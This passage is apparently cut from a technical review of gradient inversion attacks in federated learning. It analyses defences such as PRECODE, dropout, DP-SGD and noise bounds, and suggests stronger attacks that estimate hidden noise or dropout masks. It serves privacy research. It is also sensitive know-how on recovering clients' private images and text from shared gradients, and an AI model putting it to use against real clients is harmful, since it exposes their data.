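On MNIST, the average SSIM was 0.36 for LeNet and 0.22 for ResNet-18, both below the 0.4 that Scheliga and colleagues then treated as safe. It was 0.55 for the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together.

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, its kernel, at many positions in the image. Its gradient is therefore a sum over positions, each with its own random multiplier, and the noise no longer separates from the input. Suppose the layer applies its kernel at two positions, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Multipliers of 2 and 1 give a gradient of $(2,1)$, but multipliers of 1 and 2 give $(1,2)$. The noise has changed the gradient's direction, which cosine matching relies on.

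This may also explain why the small network in the 2023 paper leaked so much more than LeNet. Its parameter counts imply that the third convolutional layer applies a 5×5 kernel to a 5×5 input. The kernel fits in only one position, so the layer works like a fully connected one. An attacker can recover the 800 features the layer receives from its gradient, up to a scale factor, whatever noise the client drew. The 85.94% success rate on this network is therefore weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

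### Should the attacker keep the encoder?

In 2022, Scheliga and colleagues left out the gradients of the encoder, the decoder and the later layers, but in 2023 they kept the encoder's. The two papers also differ in network, bottleneck size and learning rate, so their results don't isolate the effect of keeping the encoder's gradient.

On a fully connected network, the choice hardly matters, because the first layer's gradient already reveals the input. In a convolutional network, the encoder may be the only layer before the sampling step whose gradient gives its input exactly, up to scale, so discarding that gradient could weaken the attack considerably.

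The encoder's gradient has two halves, and sampling affects them differently. By the chain rule, and ignoring the small penalty term,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\mu_i}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial b_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\sigma_i}=\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial b_i}.$$

The rows for the means carry noise only indirectly, through its effect on the loss. The rows for the standard deviations also contain the random number itself, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The attacker's version of those rows is therefore almost unrelated to the client's. A more selective attacker would keep the rows for the means and drop or down-weight the others. (Dividing a standard-deviation row by the matching mean row even gives an estimate of $\varepsilon_i$, so an attacker could try to estimate the noise instead of avoiding it.)

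For a single image, the encoder's gradient equals $d\,z^{\mathsf T}$, so the attacker can split it into the client's own multipliers $d$ and features $z$, each up to scale. A better attack would send the client's multipliers back through the earlier layers of the attacker's copy, in place of multipliers from a fresh draw. The correct image would then reproduce the earlier layers' gradients exactly, up to a scale factor that cosine matching ignores, and the similarity would no longer stall. Neither paper tries this, and it would not carry over directly to batches, where the encoder's gradient is a sum over several images.

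### Position and bottleneck size

If only the layers before the decoder are useful to the attacker, a designer can move the module towards the input and leave fewer of them. Scheliga and colleagues tried this on their small convolutional network, using the Ignore attack throughout. The feature counts and bottleneck sizes in the table follow from the parameter counts they report:

| Position of PRECODE | Features entering it | $K$ | Success rate | Accuracy | Added parameters |
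|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | – | – | 96.88% | 62.53% | – |
| After third convolution | 64 | 32 | 85.94% | 62.74% | 9% |
| After second convolution | 800 | 16 | 7.81% | 62.80% | 58% |
| After first convolution | 3,136 | 8 | 0.78% | 60.24% | 114% |

The paper reports conflicting figures for the middle position. A table of omitted layers shows 0% for every combination there, but the text and the table of positions both give 7.81%. The higher figure is more likely to be correct because it appears twice and the average SSIM reported with it, 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.14, is consistent with a few images scoring above 0.5.

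The bottleneck shrinks as the module moves forward, so this comparison changes both size and position. In a separate experiment with the size fixed at $K=32$, the success rate was 85.94% with the module in the last position and 1.56% with it in the first, so position matters a great deal on its own.

It is less clear that moving the module removes information. When PRECODE comes after the third convolution, an attacker can recover the 800 features entering that convolution, up to scale, from its gradient. When PRECODE comes after the second convolution, the same 800 features enter the encoder, and the attacker can recover them just as precisely from the encoder's gradient. The gradients of the first two convolutional layers are available in both cases. An ideal attacker should therefore do about as well against either network, yet the success rate fell from 85.94% to 7.81%. Much of the protection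 probably comes from the difficulty of matching gradients while the multipliers keep changing.

Bottleneck size made an equally large difference. With the module in the first position, the Ignore attack had these success rates:

| $K$ | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.78% | 34.38% |
| 16 | 2.34% | 29.69% |
| 32 | 1.56% | 33.59% |
| 64 | 7.81% | 59.38% |
| 128 | 19.53% | 82.81% |
| 256 | 61.72% | 90.62% |
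| 512 | 97.66% | 100% |

Even the smallest bottlenecks failed to protect about a third of the MNIST digits. At $K=512$, the attack succeeded on one more CIFAR-10 image than without the defence, although the average SSIM was lower (0.72 against 0.87).

Scheliga and colleagues explain that a larger bottleneck gives the attacker more encoder gradients to match. For a single image, though, every row of the encoder's gradient is the same features scaled by a multiplier, so extra rows add no information about those features. The extra rows more likely help by averaging out the noise. With more multipliers, the agreement between the client's multipliers and the attacker's varies less from step to step, which gives the optimiser a steadier signal.

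The original tests showed none of this. When Scheliga and colleagues included the whole gradient in the matching loss, they found that bottleneck size made no notable difference and that placing the module too close to the input slightly improved reconstructions. They chose a large bottleneck near the output, which later proved to be the weaker choice in both size and position.

Early placement also adds many parameters, because the encoder and decoder need a weight for every combination of feature and bottleneck value. In the first position of Scheliga and colleagues' small network, the original default of $K=256$ would add about 2.4 million parameters to a model with 66,000, and the Ignore attack would still reconstruct 61.72% of the CIFAR-10 images. They later designed a convolutional version of the module to avoid adding so many parameters.

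## Dropout: estimating the hidden randomness instead of discarding it

An attacker facing PRECODE can keep the layers before the sampling step and discard the rest, but dropout often leaves no comparable group of layers unaffected by randomness. A transformer, for example, can apply dropout right after its input embedding and then several times in every block, so almost every layer receives randomised inputs. Scheliga and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct the client's random choices along with the image.

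### Why the two simple options fail

A dropout layer multiplies the features $z$ that reach it by a mask $\psi$ of zeros and ones and rescales the result:

$$\tilde z=\frac{1}{1-p}\,\psi\odot z .$$

Each mask entry is 0 with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and the client draws new masks for every image at every training step. The rescaling keeps the average size of each feature the same.

Suppose a layer has the features $(2,1)$, the dropout rate is one half and the client draws the mask $(1,0)$. The next layer's input is then $(4,0)$, so the gradient is zero for every weight in that layer that multiplies the second feature.

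An attacker who switches dropout off gets $(2,1)$ from the correct image. Its cosine similarity to $(4,0)$ is 0.89, and the optimiser can raise this to 1 only by finding a wrong image whose second feature is 0. An attacker who draws a fresh mask at each step gets $(4,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(4,2)$ or $(0,0)$ with equal probability. The right mask comes up a quarter of the time in this small example, but a layer of 512 neurons has $2^{512}$ possible masks.

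In a large layer whose features are of similar size, the correct image gives a similarity of about $\sqrt{1-p}$ with dropout off and $1-p$ with a fresh mask. At a dropout rate of $p = 0.25$, these are 0.87 and 0.75. Switching dropout off therefore gives a closer and steadier match.

Scheliga and colleagues measured the effect with the attack of Geiping and colleagues on 128 single images. They used a fully connected network with three dropout layers and a small vision transformer. These are the average SSIMs, with a dropout rate of 0.25 where dropout was on:

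| Network and data | No dropout | Dropout | Dropout, attacker has the true masks | Accuracy without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 98.53%, 98.28% |
| Vision transformer, MNIST | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 98.76%, 98.98% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 54.72%, 52.52% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 64.47%, 70.83% |

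Dropout looked like an ideal defence on the transformer because it stopped the attack and improved accuracy. The number of mask values in the paper implies that this transformer has 17 dropout layers, which probably explains why the mismatch harmed the attack so much more there than in the fully connected network.

The drop in SSIM overstates how well dropout protects the fully connected network, because an attacker could still recover the image from the first layer's gradient by division, as with PRECODE.

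### What the true masks are worth

For the fourth column of the table, Scheliga and colleagues gave the attacker the client's masks and changed nothing else. The transformer's SSIM on MNIST rose back from 0.04 to 0.99. Dropout had removed hardly any information about the image from the gradient, and the attack had failed earlier because the attacker's network differed from the client's.

When the attacker had the true masks, the attack worked better on the transformer with dropout than on a network without it. On MNIST, reconstruction quality was 27.17 decibels without dropout, and 33.13, 35.88 and 37.97 at dropout rates of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Scheliga and colleagues explain that the zeros caused by dropout match automatically, which leaves fewer gradient values to match.

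That makes the search easier but gives the attacker no extra information about the image. Someone attacking an undefended network also knows exactly which network produced the gradient.

Dropout may also help the attacker by separating the patches that the transformer cuts an image into. The transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so a weight's gradient is a sum over patches. Each patch has its own dropout mask, and at a rate of 0.75 a neuron is active for only about a quarter of the patches, so the sum mixes fewer of them. Enthoven and Al-Ars, whose work Scheliga and colleagues cite, found that dropout after the first fully connected layer similarly made it easier to calculate images from the gradient of a larger batch.

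### The Dropout Inversion Attack

A real server doesn't have the client's masks, so the Dropout Inversion Attack treats them as further unknowns. It works like ordinary gradient matching, with two additions:

1. At the start, the attacker draws a random mask for each dropout layer and applies these masks in its own copy of the network.
2. At each step, it differentiates the matching loss with respect to the mask entries as well as the pixels, adjusts both, and limits the mask entries to between 0 and 1.

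Because the attacker keeps its masks from one step to the next, the candidate gradient no longer varies randomly between steps. The client's mask entries are all 0 or 1, but the attacker's can take any value from 0 to 1 so that the optimiser can adjust them gradually. Rounding them during optimisation made the attack unstable.

Scheliga and colleagues also add a penalty that keeps the share of dropped neurons close to the known rate. For masks $\psi^{(i)}$ of length $n_i$, it is

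$$\Omega(\Psi)=\sum_i\left|\,p-\Big(1-\frac{\|\psi^{(i)}\|}{n_i}\Big)\right| ,$$

where $\|\psi^{(i)}\|$ stands for the sum of the mask entries. For a layer of 512 neurons and a rate of 0.25, the penalty is zero when the entries add up to 384. It improved reconstructions from the transformer noticeably, especially for batches, and made little difference on the fully connected network, where they were already nearly perfect.

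The penalty differs from $\log p(r')$, the term that joint estimation would use in theory. At a rate of 0.25, each neuron is more likely to stay on than not, so the single most probable mask keeps every neuron on. But with 512 neurons, a client would draw that mask with a probability of about $10^{-64}$. The theoretical term would pull the attacker towards this untypical mask, while the penalty pulls it towards the usual number of dropped neurons. The penalty is still a crude description of a mask, since a value of 0.75 in every position also satisfies it.

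On ImageNet, Scheliga and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16, a standard-sized vision transformer, at the dropout rate of 0.1 that its designers recommend. The ordinary attack reached an average SSIM of 0.56 without dropout. With dropout, it reached only 0.01, while the Dropout Inversion Attack reached 0.72.

On convolutional networks with one dropout layer before the output layer, the new attack did equally well at every dropout rate. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack's score fell from 0.64 without dropout to 0.28, 0.15 and 0.08 as the rate rose, while the new attack's score stayed between 0.70 and 0.71. Scheliga and colleagues think this is because the gradients of the other layers retain enough information.

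The output layer's gradient also helps, because its columns of zeros reveal the dropout mask. That mask determines which neurons pass derivatives back to the earlier layers, so an attacker who discarded the output layer's gradient as "random" would lose evidence about the noise in the other layers' gradients.

Scheliga and colleagues tried reading masks directly from such zeros, which works for a single image if the activation function doesn't produce zeros of its own. This worked no better than optimising the masks. In most of the transformer's layers, an attacker can read little of the mask this way, because a row of the gradient is zero only if the client dropped the corresponding neuron for every patch.

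### Did the attack find the masks?

On the fully connected network, the estimated masks were close to the true ones. At a dropout rate of 0.25 on MNIST, the mean squared difference between them was 0.01.

On the transformer, the difference was 0.35, although the reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.96. Two unrelated masks at this rate differ in 37.5% of their entries, which would give 0.375. An attacker who simply set every entry to 0.75 would have scored 0.19. (These comparisons treat the published distance as an average per mask entry, as its size implies.)

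Scheliga and colleagues conclude that the attack finds a suitable approximation of the client's network, and observe that reconstructions are better when the masks are closer. But most of the transformer's estimated mask entries can't have been close to the truth. The attacker only needs the image, though, and many entries probably have little effect on the gradient. The others may work less as estimates than as adjustable values that absorb the mismatch.

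### Higher rates and larger batches

The transformer's results on MNIST show how the attack weakens:

| Dropout rate | 1 image | 4 images | 8 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Every image in a batch has its own dropout masks. For one MNIST image, the attacker estimates 784 pixel values and 326,400 mask values. For 16 images, the total rises to 5.2 million values, but the client still sends only one gradient, averaged over the batch. Averaging also hides the zeros in each image's gradient, because a weight's averaged gradient is zero only if dropout removed its contribution for every image.

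Higher dropout rates mainly make the masks harder to estimate. At a rate of 0.75, an attacker with the true masks still scored 1.00 on the transformer, but the attacker who had to estimate them scored 0.78.

On the fully connected network at the same dropout rate, estimating the masks worked better than knowing them, with an SSIM of 0.90 against 0.82. Knowing the masks can't give the attacker less information, so the gain must come from an easier search. Estimated mask entries can lie between 0 and 1, which lets some signal through neurons that the true mask shuts off completely.

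The attack's results also vary between experiments. In preliminary tests on single CIFAR-10 images with the transformer at a dropout rate of 0.25, one set of runs averaged an SSIM of 0.50 and another averaged 0.87.

All these attacks assume that the client takes a single training step. If the client takes several local steps, it draws new masks at each one, and Scheliga and colleagues expect this to make the attack massively more complex. Their results therefore don't show that the attack would work against ordinary federated averaging.

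### Averaging over masks

A Bayes-optimal attacker would marginalise over the dropout masks, but the fully connected network's three dropout layers have $2^{1536}$ possible mask combinations, or about $10^{462}$. The attacker also can't average one gradient entry at a time, as it could in the random-pruning example, because each mask entry affects many gradient entries.

Joint estimation may lose little compared with marginalising over the masks. Once the masks are fixed, the gradient contains no other noise, so only combinations of image and masks that reproduce it exactly have nonzero likelihood. If all those combinations contain the same image, the two methods give the same answer. They could disagree if the client also added noise to the gradient, or if the batch were so large that different sets of images fitted the gradient equally well.

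Averaging the network's *gradients* over many random draws is a different method, from research on adversarial examples (images altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* against classifiers defended with randomness. One defence was stochastic activation pruning, a relative of dropout in which a neuron's chance of being dropped depends on its activation. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack. By averaging ten draws at each of many steps, Athalye and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9% when each pixel could change by up to 1.5% of its range, and to 0% at 3.1%.

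Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers' strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, and they had dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging over the random choices reduced the accuracy to 0%. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that a classifier using many random transformations had looked stronger than it was, because the earlier attack only approximated the transformations' gradients.

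Averaging suits these attacks because the classifier will make its random draw after the attacker has finished, so the altered image has to work for most draws. In gradient inversion, the client has already made its draw, and the attacker wants to explain the one gradient that resulted.

Averaging fails against dropout because it has roughly the same effect as switching dropout off, which also fails. In the example with features $(2,1)$, the average of the four possible inputs to the next layer is $(2,1)$, the same input the attacker gets with dropout off. In a deep network the two are only approximately equal, but averaging still only reduces the variation and leaves the attacker with the wrong network.

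*CENSOR* (2025) proposes a defence that replaces each layer's gradient with a random one at right angles to it, and tests it against a gradient inversion attacker who averages over simulated draws. Averaging changed the attacker's result from 13.32 to 13.39 decibels on ImageNet and from 9.90 to 9.82 on pictures of faces. *CENSOR* takes this as evidence of robustness against adaptive attacks. But random directions at right angles to a gradient largely cancel when averaged, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who use the known distribution in some other way.

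### Estimating PRECODE's noise

Joint estimation is easier to apply to PRECODE than to dropout. Scheliga and colleagues designed PRECODE to compute $b=\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon$, with the random numbers $\varepsilon$ separate from the network's parameters, so that a client can train the network by ordinary differentiation. This separation also lets an attacker differentiate the matching loss with respect to a guessed $\varepsilon'$. The noise is continuous, so the attacker doesn't have to replace zeros and ones with values in between, as they would with a dropout mask.

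*SVDefense* reports such an attack. It starts from the attack of Geiping and colleagues, adds a guessed random vector and optimises that vector together with the image. On MNIST, reconstruction quality against PRECODE rose from 3.57 to 57.42 decibels. On other data, the attack did at least about as well against PRECODE as the ordinary attack did against no defence:

| Data and network | SSIM, no defence | SSIM, PRECODE with estimated noise |
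|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST), ResNet-18 | 0.952 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, LeNet, batches of 16 | 0.509 | 0.929 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.485 | 0.485 |

The ImageNet test on LeNet used the attack of Yue and colleagues, which sharpens its results with a trained network.

On ResNet-18, estimating the noise appears to work far better than discarding the layers it affects. Estimating it gives a mean squared error on CIFAR-10 that rounds to 0.0000, which corresponds to at least 43 decibels, while the Ignore attack reached 10.19 decibels on the same kind of network. The two experiments differ in some details, but these can hardly explain a gap of more than 30 decibels.

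The discarded layers contain useful evidence about the noise. For a single image, the decoder's gradient gives the client's sample $b$ up to a scale factor. At PRECODE's default size, the attacker has to find only 256 random numbers, and the decoder's gradient for a ResNet-18 has about 131,000 entries. The Ignore attack leaves out all of these entries, although they would help account for the noise that remains in the earlier layers.

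It is less clear why reconstruction worked better with PRECODE than with no defence. An attacker can also read the features of an undefended network from its output layer, so the module doesn't obviously reveal anything new. More likely, its extra layers make the search easier. Independent replication would also be useful, because *SVDefense* promotes a rival defence and describes the attack on PRECODE in a single sentence, without mentioning any penalty for improbable noise.

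The same method worked on two other hidden quantities. One defence hides the learning rate a client uses to scale its update. Estimating that rate along with the image raised the quality of Zhu and colleagues' attack from 12.86 to 31.24 decibels. Another defence hides the range of values used to round the gradient, and estimating that range raised the quality of Geiping and colleagues' attack from 4.34 to 45.75 decibels.

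### Dropout when training language models

Attacks on language models have mostly avoided the problem. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025, first presented in October 2024) found that the code of earlier attacks switched dropout off during the client's training, although clients normally leave it on. Their own attack, GRAB, alternates between optimising numerical representations of the words together with the dropout masks and searching for the best word order.

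They tested GRAB on clients that trained BERT and RoBERTa, two families of text-classification models, with dropout on and the word-embedding layers frozen. The scores below are for single sentences and measure the overlap between recovered and original words, where 100 means that the attack recovered them all:

| Model | Layers | Masks not estimated | Masks estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small BERT | 6 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
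| BERT-base | 12 | 76.9 | 87.7 |
| BERT-large, default attack settings | 24 | 14.3 | 70.2 |
| BERT-large, tuned attack settings | 24 | 64.6 | 84.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, tuned attack settings | 24 | 7.1 | 74.1 |

Estimating the masks helps more in deeper models, which have more dropout layers. But dropout wasn't the only obstacle. In the two rows for BERT-large, better optimiser settings alone raised the score from 14.3 to 64.6, so tuning could also produce most of the apparent gain from mask estimation at the default settings.

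Dropout also hampered the attack without mask estimation less on text than on images. GRAB still recovered most words from BERT-base without estimating any masks, whereas the ordinary attack on ViT-B/16 recovered almost nothing at a dropout rate of 0.1. Text probably tolerates more error because the attacker only has to get closer to the right word than to any other in the vocabulary.

A client could try to restore the protection by dropping more neurons. Feng and colleagues raised the dropout rate on BERT-base from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that GRAB still recovered a large part of the text. The higher rate also reduced the model's classification score from 0.77 to 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

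## Defences that leave no part of the gradient clean

An attacker who discards part of a gradient needs the rest to be clean or nearly clean, so the defender can respond by disturbing the rest as well.

### Noise in front of the bottleneck

Scheliga and colleagues proposed one such defence, PRECODE with partial perturbation (PPP), in the same 2022 paper as their first attack on PRECODE. The client keeps PRECODE near the output and adds Gaussian noise to the gradients of all the layers before it. An attacker who discards the gradients of PRECODE and the later layers then has only noisy gradients to match.

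On CIFAR-10, they compared PPP with the same noise added to every layer of a network without PRECODE. Both networks are fully connected, and the attack on PPP discards the gradients of PRECODE and the later layers:

| Noise (standard deviation) | SSIM, noise on every layer | SSIM, PPP | Accuracy, noise on every layer | Accuracy, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 60.08% | 59.76% |
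| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 59.81% | 59.64% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 55.69% | 56.51% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 25.55% | 48.99% |

At a noise level of 0.01, PPP stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy (the undefended network reached 59.91%), but the same noise without PRECODE did not stop it. With PPP, the attacker is left with fewer gradient entries across which the noise can average out, and PRECODE's sampling disturbs those entries too. At a noise level of 0.5, leaving the later layers free of noise kept accuracy more than 23 percentage points higher.

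A noise level of 0.01 wasn't enough on MNIST, where the average SSIM was 0.47, above the group's safety threshold of 0.4. On convolutional networks, the noise added almost nothing to PRECODE's effect. LeNet's SSIM on MNIST, for example, was 0.36 with or without the noise. The noise made more difference on the vision transformer, where it lowered the SSIM on MNIST from 0.55 to 0.36.

The accuracy and leakage figures also come from different experimental setups. In the accuracy tests, each client trained for a full epoch before adding noise, and the server averaged ten clients' updates, which cancels some of the noise. The attacks target the gradient of a single image after one training step.

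PPP also has a weakness: it adds no noise to the gradient of PRECODE's encoder, so an attacker can use that gradient to recover the encoder's input up to scale. In this network, the input is 1,024 features computed from the image. These may not determine all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, but an attacker could combine them with the noisy gradients of the earlier layers. The attack in these tests ignores the encoder's gradient, so it couldn't expose this weakness.

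### A random layer near the input

The group's second answer was the convolutional version of PRECODE, which is small enough to place near the input. Scheliga and colleagues call it the convolutional variational bottleneck, and it works in three steps:

1. Two convolutions turn the incoming feature maps into a map of means and a map of standard deviations.
2. The client draws a random number for every position and channel, and uses it to sample a value from the corresponding Gaussian.
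3. A third convolution, which looks at one position at a time, turns the samples into feature maps of the original shape.

The module has $2k^2cK+Kc$ weights for $c$ incoming channels, $K$ bottleneck channels and $k\times k$ kernels, regardless of image size. After the first layer of the paper's small convolutional network, a version with 3×3 kernels adds 3.68% to the parameter count, while PRECODE adds 114%.

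The main tests used 5×5 kernels and eight channels. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from 96.88% to 0%, and the average SSIM fell from 0.87 to 0.21. Accuracy rose from 62.53% to 67.17%.

The attack discards the gradients of every layer after the sampling step, and those layers now make up most of the network. This leaves only the gradients of the first layer and the bottleneck's encoder, about 7,600 of the model's 72,000 gradient entries. The encoder's gradient also reveals less than PRECODE's, because it is a sum over 196 positions in the feature map and no longer gives the encoder's input directly.

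The higher accuracy may have little to do with the randomness. With 1×1 kernels, accuracy was 62.01%, slightly below the undefended network, and it rose to 68.23% with 7×7 kernels. The bottleneck adds convolutions, so a fairer comparison would give the undefended network similar layers without the sampling.

The protection held up fairly well on other networks and data. The attack's success rate was 0% for a ResNet-18 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, 7.03% for a vision transformer on MNIST and 7.81% for chest X-rays. Widening the bottleneck weakened the protection. With 64 channels instead of eight, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 26.56%.

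Scheliga and colleagues tested the module against Geiping and colleagues' attack and against iDLG and CPL, two refinements of Zhu and colleagues' attack. In all three tests, the attacker ignored the gradients of the random layers. Only the test with Geiping and colleagues' attack is demanding, because iDLG succeeded on just 47.66% of undefended CIFAR-10 images and CPL on 22.66%.

All three attacks search for an image by gradient matching. The tests don't include attackers who use an image generator or a learned reconstruction model, or who estimate the bottleneck's noise, as the attack in *SVDefense* does against PRECODE. For a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker who estimates the noise would search for 1,568 noise values and 3,072 pixel values, using about 72,000 gradient entries. These entries are probably enough to determine both, although the search may be hard. A success rate of 0% therefore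 means that discarding fails against this module, but other strategies might still work.

### Noise on every entry

If the client adds equally strong, independent noise to every gradient entry, no part of the gradient is cleaner than the rest. Euclidean matching already gives the entries the correct relative weights, so an attacker who discards some of them only loses evidence.

DP-SGD adds noise in this way to obtain differential privacy, a limit on how much any single record can affect what an observer sees. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training procedure $\mathcal M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs $D$ and $D'$ in either order and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

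$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the output looks almost the same with or without the record. The term $\delta$, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a client trained on a certain photograph. If we ignore $\delta$, seeing the gradient can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so with $\varepsilon=1$ the attacker can become at most 73% sure. Swapping one candidate photograph for another means removing one record and adding another, so the odds between the two candidates can change by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$.

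The guarantee covers attackers who discard parts of the gradient. Whatever an attacker does with a gradient $g$ is some function $f(g)$, and $f(g)$ lies in $S$ exactly when $g$ lies in the set of gradients that $f$ maps into $S$. The inequality already holds for that set. The guarantee therefore also covers attackers who down-weight entries, marginalise or use an image generator, and even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a success rate from an experiment applies only to the attacks tested.

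*CENSOR* notes that either the server or the client can apply differential privacy. If the server adds noise after collecting the gradients, the noise protects clients from people who later see the model, but not from the server, which has already seen the gradients without noise. To protect against a curious server, the client must add the noise before sending its gradients. The guarantee is also weaker for anything that several records have in common. If a client holds 50 similar photographs of one person, the limit for the whole group is $50\varepsilon$.

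### What the guarantee costs

In DP-SGD, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping threshold times a chosen noise multiplier. Scheliga and colleagues measured accuracy and leakage on their small convolutional network with a clipping threshold of 20. They report no values of $\varepsilon$, but the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives the approximate values below for a single step with $\delta=10^{-5}$:

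| Noise multiplier | $\varepsilon$, one step | Success rate, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success rate, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 96.88% | 62.53% | 100% | 99.10% |
| 0.001 | 504,000 | 5.47% | 60.73% | 85.16% | 98.97% |
| 0.01 | 5,400 | 0% | 60.77% | 0% | 98.87% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 0% | 59.02% | 0% | 98.17% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0% | 49.87% | 0% | 94.73% |

A multiplier of 0.01 stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but its $\varepsilon$ of 5,400 guarantees practically nothing. Even a multiplier of 1, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 12 points, gives only a modest guarantee for one step. The privacy loss adds up over a full training run, although training on random subsets of the data reduces how much each step contributes.

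The experiment and the guarantee differ because the experiment's attack searches for an image, while differential privacy must also protect against an attacker who checks a suspected one. At a multiplier of 0.01, the noise in each of the 66,000 entries has a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise as a whole has a length of about 51, while clipping limits the gradient's length to 20, so a search that starts from a random image has little signal to guide it. But an attacker who already suspects a particular image can compute its gradient and measure how far the observed gradient extends in that direction. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the image could stand out by up to 100 standard deviations.

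For a strongly convex loss and a fixed learning rate $\eta$, Ren and Zhang show that the noise raises the final training loss by at most $\eta\, l\, a^2\sigma^2/2c$, where $a$ is the clipping threshold, $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, and $l$ and $c$ describe the curvature of the loss. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches the optimum but the noise doesn't, so the noise eventually becomes larger than the gradient.

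Their own defence, called NODE, tries to avoid this by adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient. The noise shrinks with the gradient, and the cosine similarity between the true gradient and the gradient the client sends stays at a fixed value. Every entry can still change, but NODE does not provide differential privacy. An attacker with a list of candidate images can compute each one's gradient and check whether its similarity to the observed gradient equals the fixed value. The correct image will match exactly, and a wrong one almost certainly won't.

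### A lower limit on reconstruction error

Differential privacy limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a record was present. A defender may prefer a direct statement about reconstruction, such as the smallest average error any attacker could achieve.

Some published limits of this kind apply only to certain attackers. Ren and Zhang derive a minimum distance between the true input and any input whose gradient equals the noisy gradient exactly. A good attacker doesn't try to match the noise. Suppose that a client sends 100 copies of one number, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The leading term of their formula gives a distance of 1, but an attacker who averages the copies has a typical error of only 0.1. (The theorem assumes that some input reproduces the noisy gradient, which usually fails when the gradient has more entries than the input.)

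Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024), in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, derive a limit for every attacker from a result in statistics, the Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound. The result uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of an observation changes when the unknown input changes. Write $J_F(x)$ for the Fisher information that the defended gradient carries about the input, and $J_P$ for the corresponding matrix for the prior. If the input has $d$ values, any reconstruction method $R$ satisfies

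$$\mathbb E\,\|R(g)-x\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{d^2}{\mathbb E_x[\operatorname{tr}J_F(x)]+d\,\lambda_{\max}(J_P)} ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. More information in the gradient or in the prior makes the denominator larger and the limit lower.

The one-number example from earlier shows how it works. The input has a standard deviation of 1, so the prior's information is 1. An observation with noise of standard deviation $s$ adds $1/s^2$. Two observations with noise levels of 0.5 and 3 therefore give a limit of

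$$\frac{1}{1+4+\tfrac19}\approx0.196 ,$$

which is exactly the error of the attacker who weights both correctly. An attacker who discards the noisier observation loses the term $1/9$, and the limit rises to 0.200.

The bound rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs fill the whole space, or a bounded open region with a piecewise smooth boundary.
- The joint probability density of input and observation has integrable derivatives.
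- The attacker's average error (bias) is finite for every input.
- Differentiation and integration can be swapped in the relevant formula.
- The bias times the prior density tends to zero at the boundary.

A uniform prior on pixel values between 0 and 1 generally violates the last assumption, because its density doesn't fall to zero at the edges. Chen and colleagues say that adding a little Gaussian noise to the training images satisfies all five assumptions. The defence must also be noisy, because if the client sends exact gradient values, the Fisher information is infinite and the limit is zero.

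For images, the bound can be very loose. Take two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and suppose the client sends no gradient. The best guess then has a total squared error of 2. But because the pixels are nearly equal under the prior, the largest eigenvalue of $J_P$ is 100, and the formula guarantees an error of only $4/200=0.02$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't tight.

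Their proof mistakenly describes the eigenvalue as the smallest, but the formula is correct with the largest. In the same example, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.5 and would give a limit of 3.98, which an attacker could beat by guessing the average.

The bound also applies to an average over images, so a defence could satisfy it and still expose some images badly. The guarantee of differential privacy, by contrast, holds for every record.

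### Choosing where to put the noise

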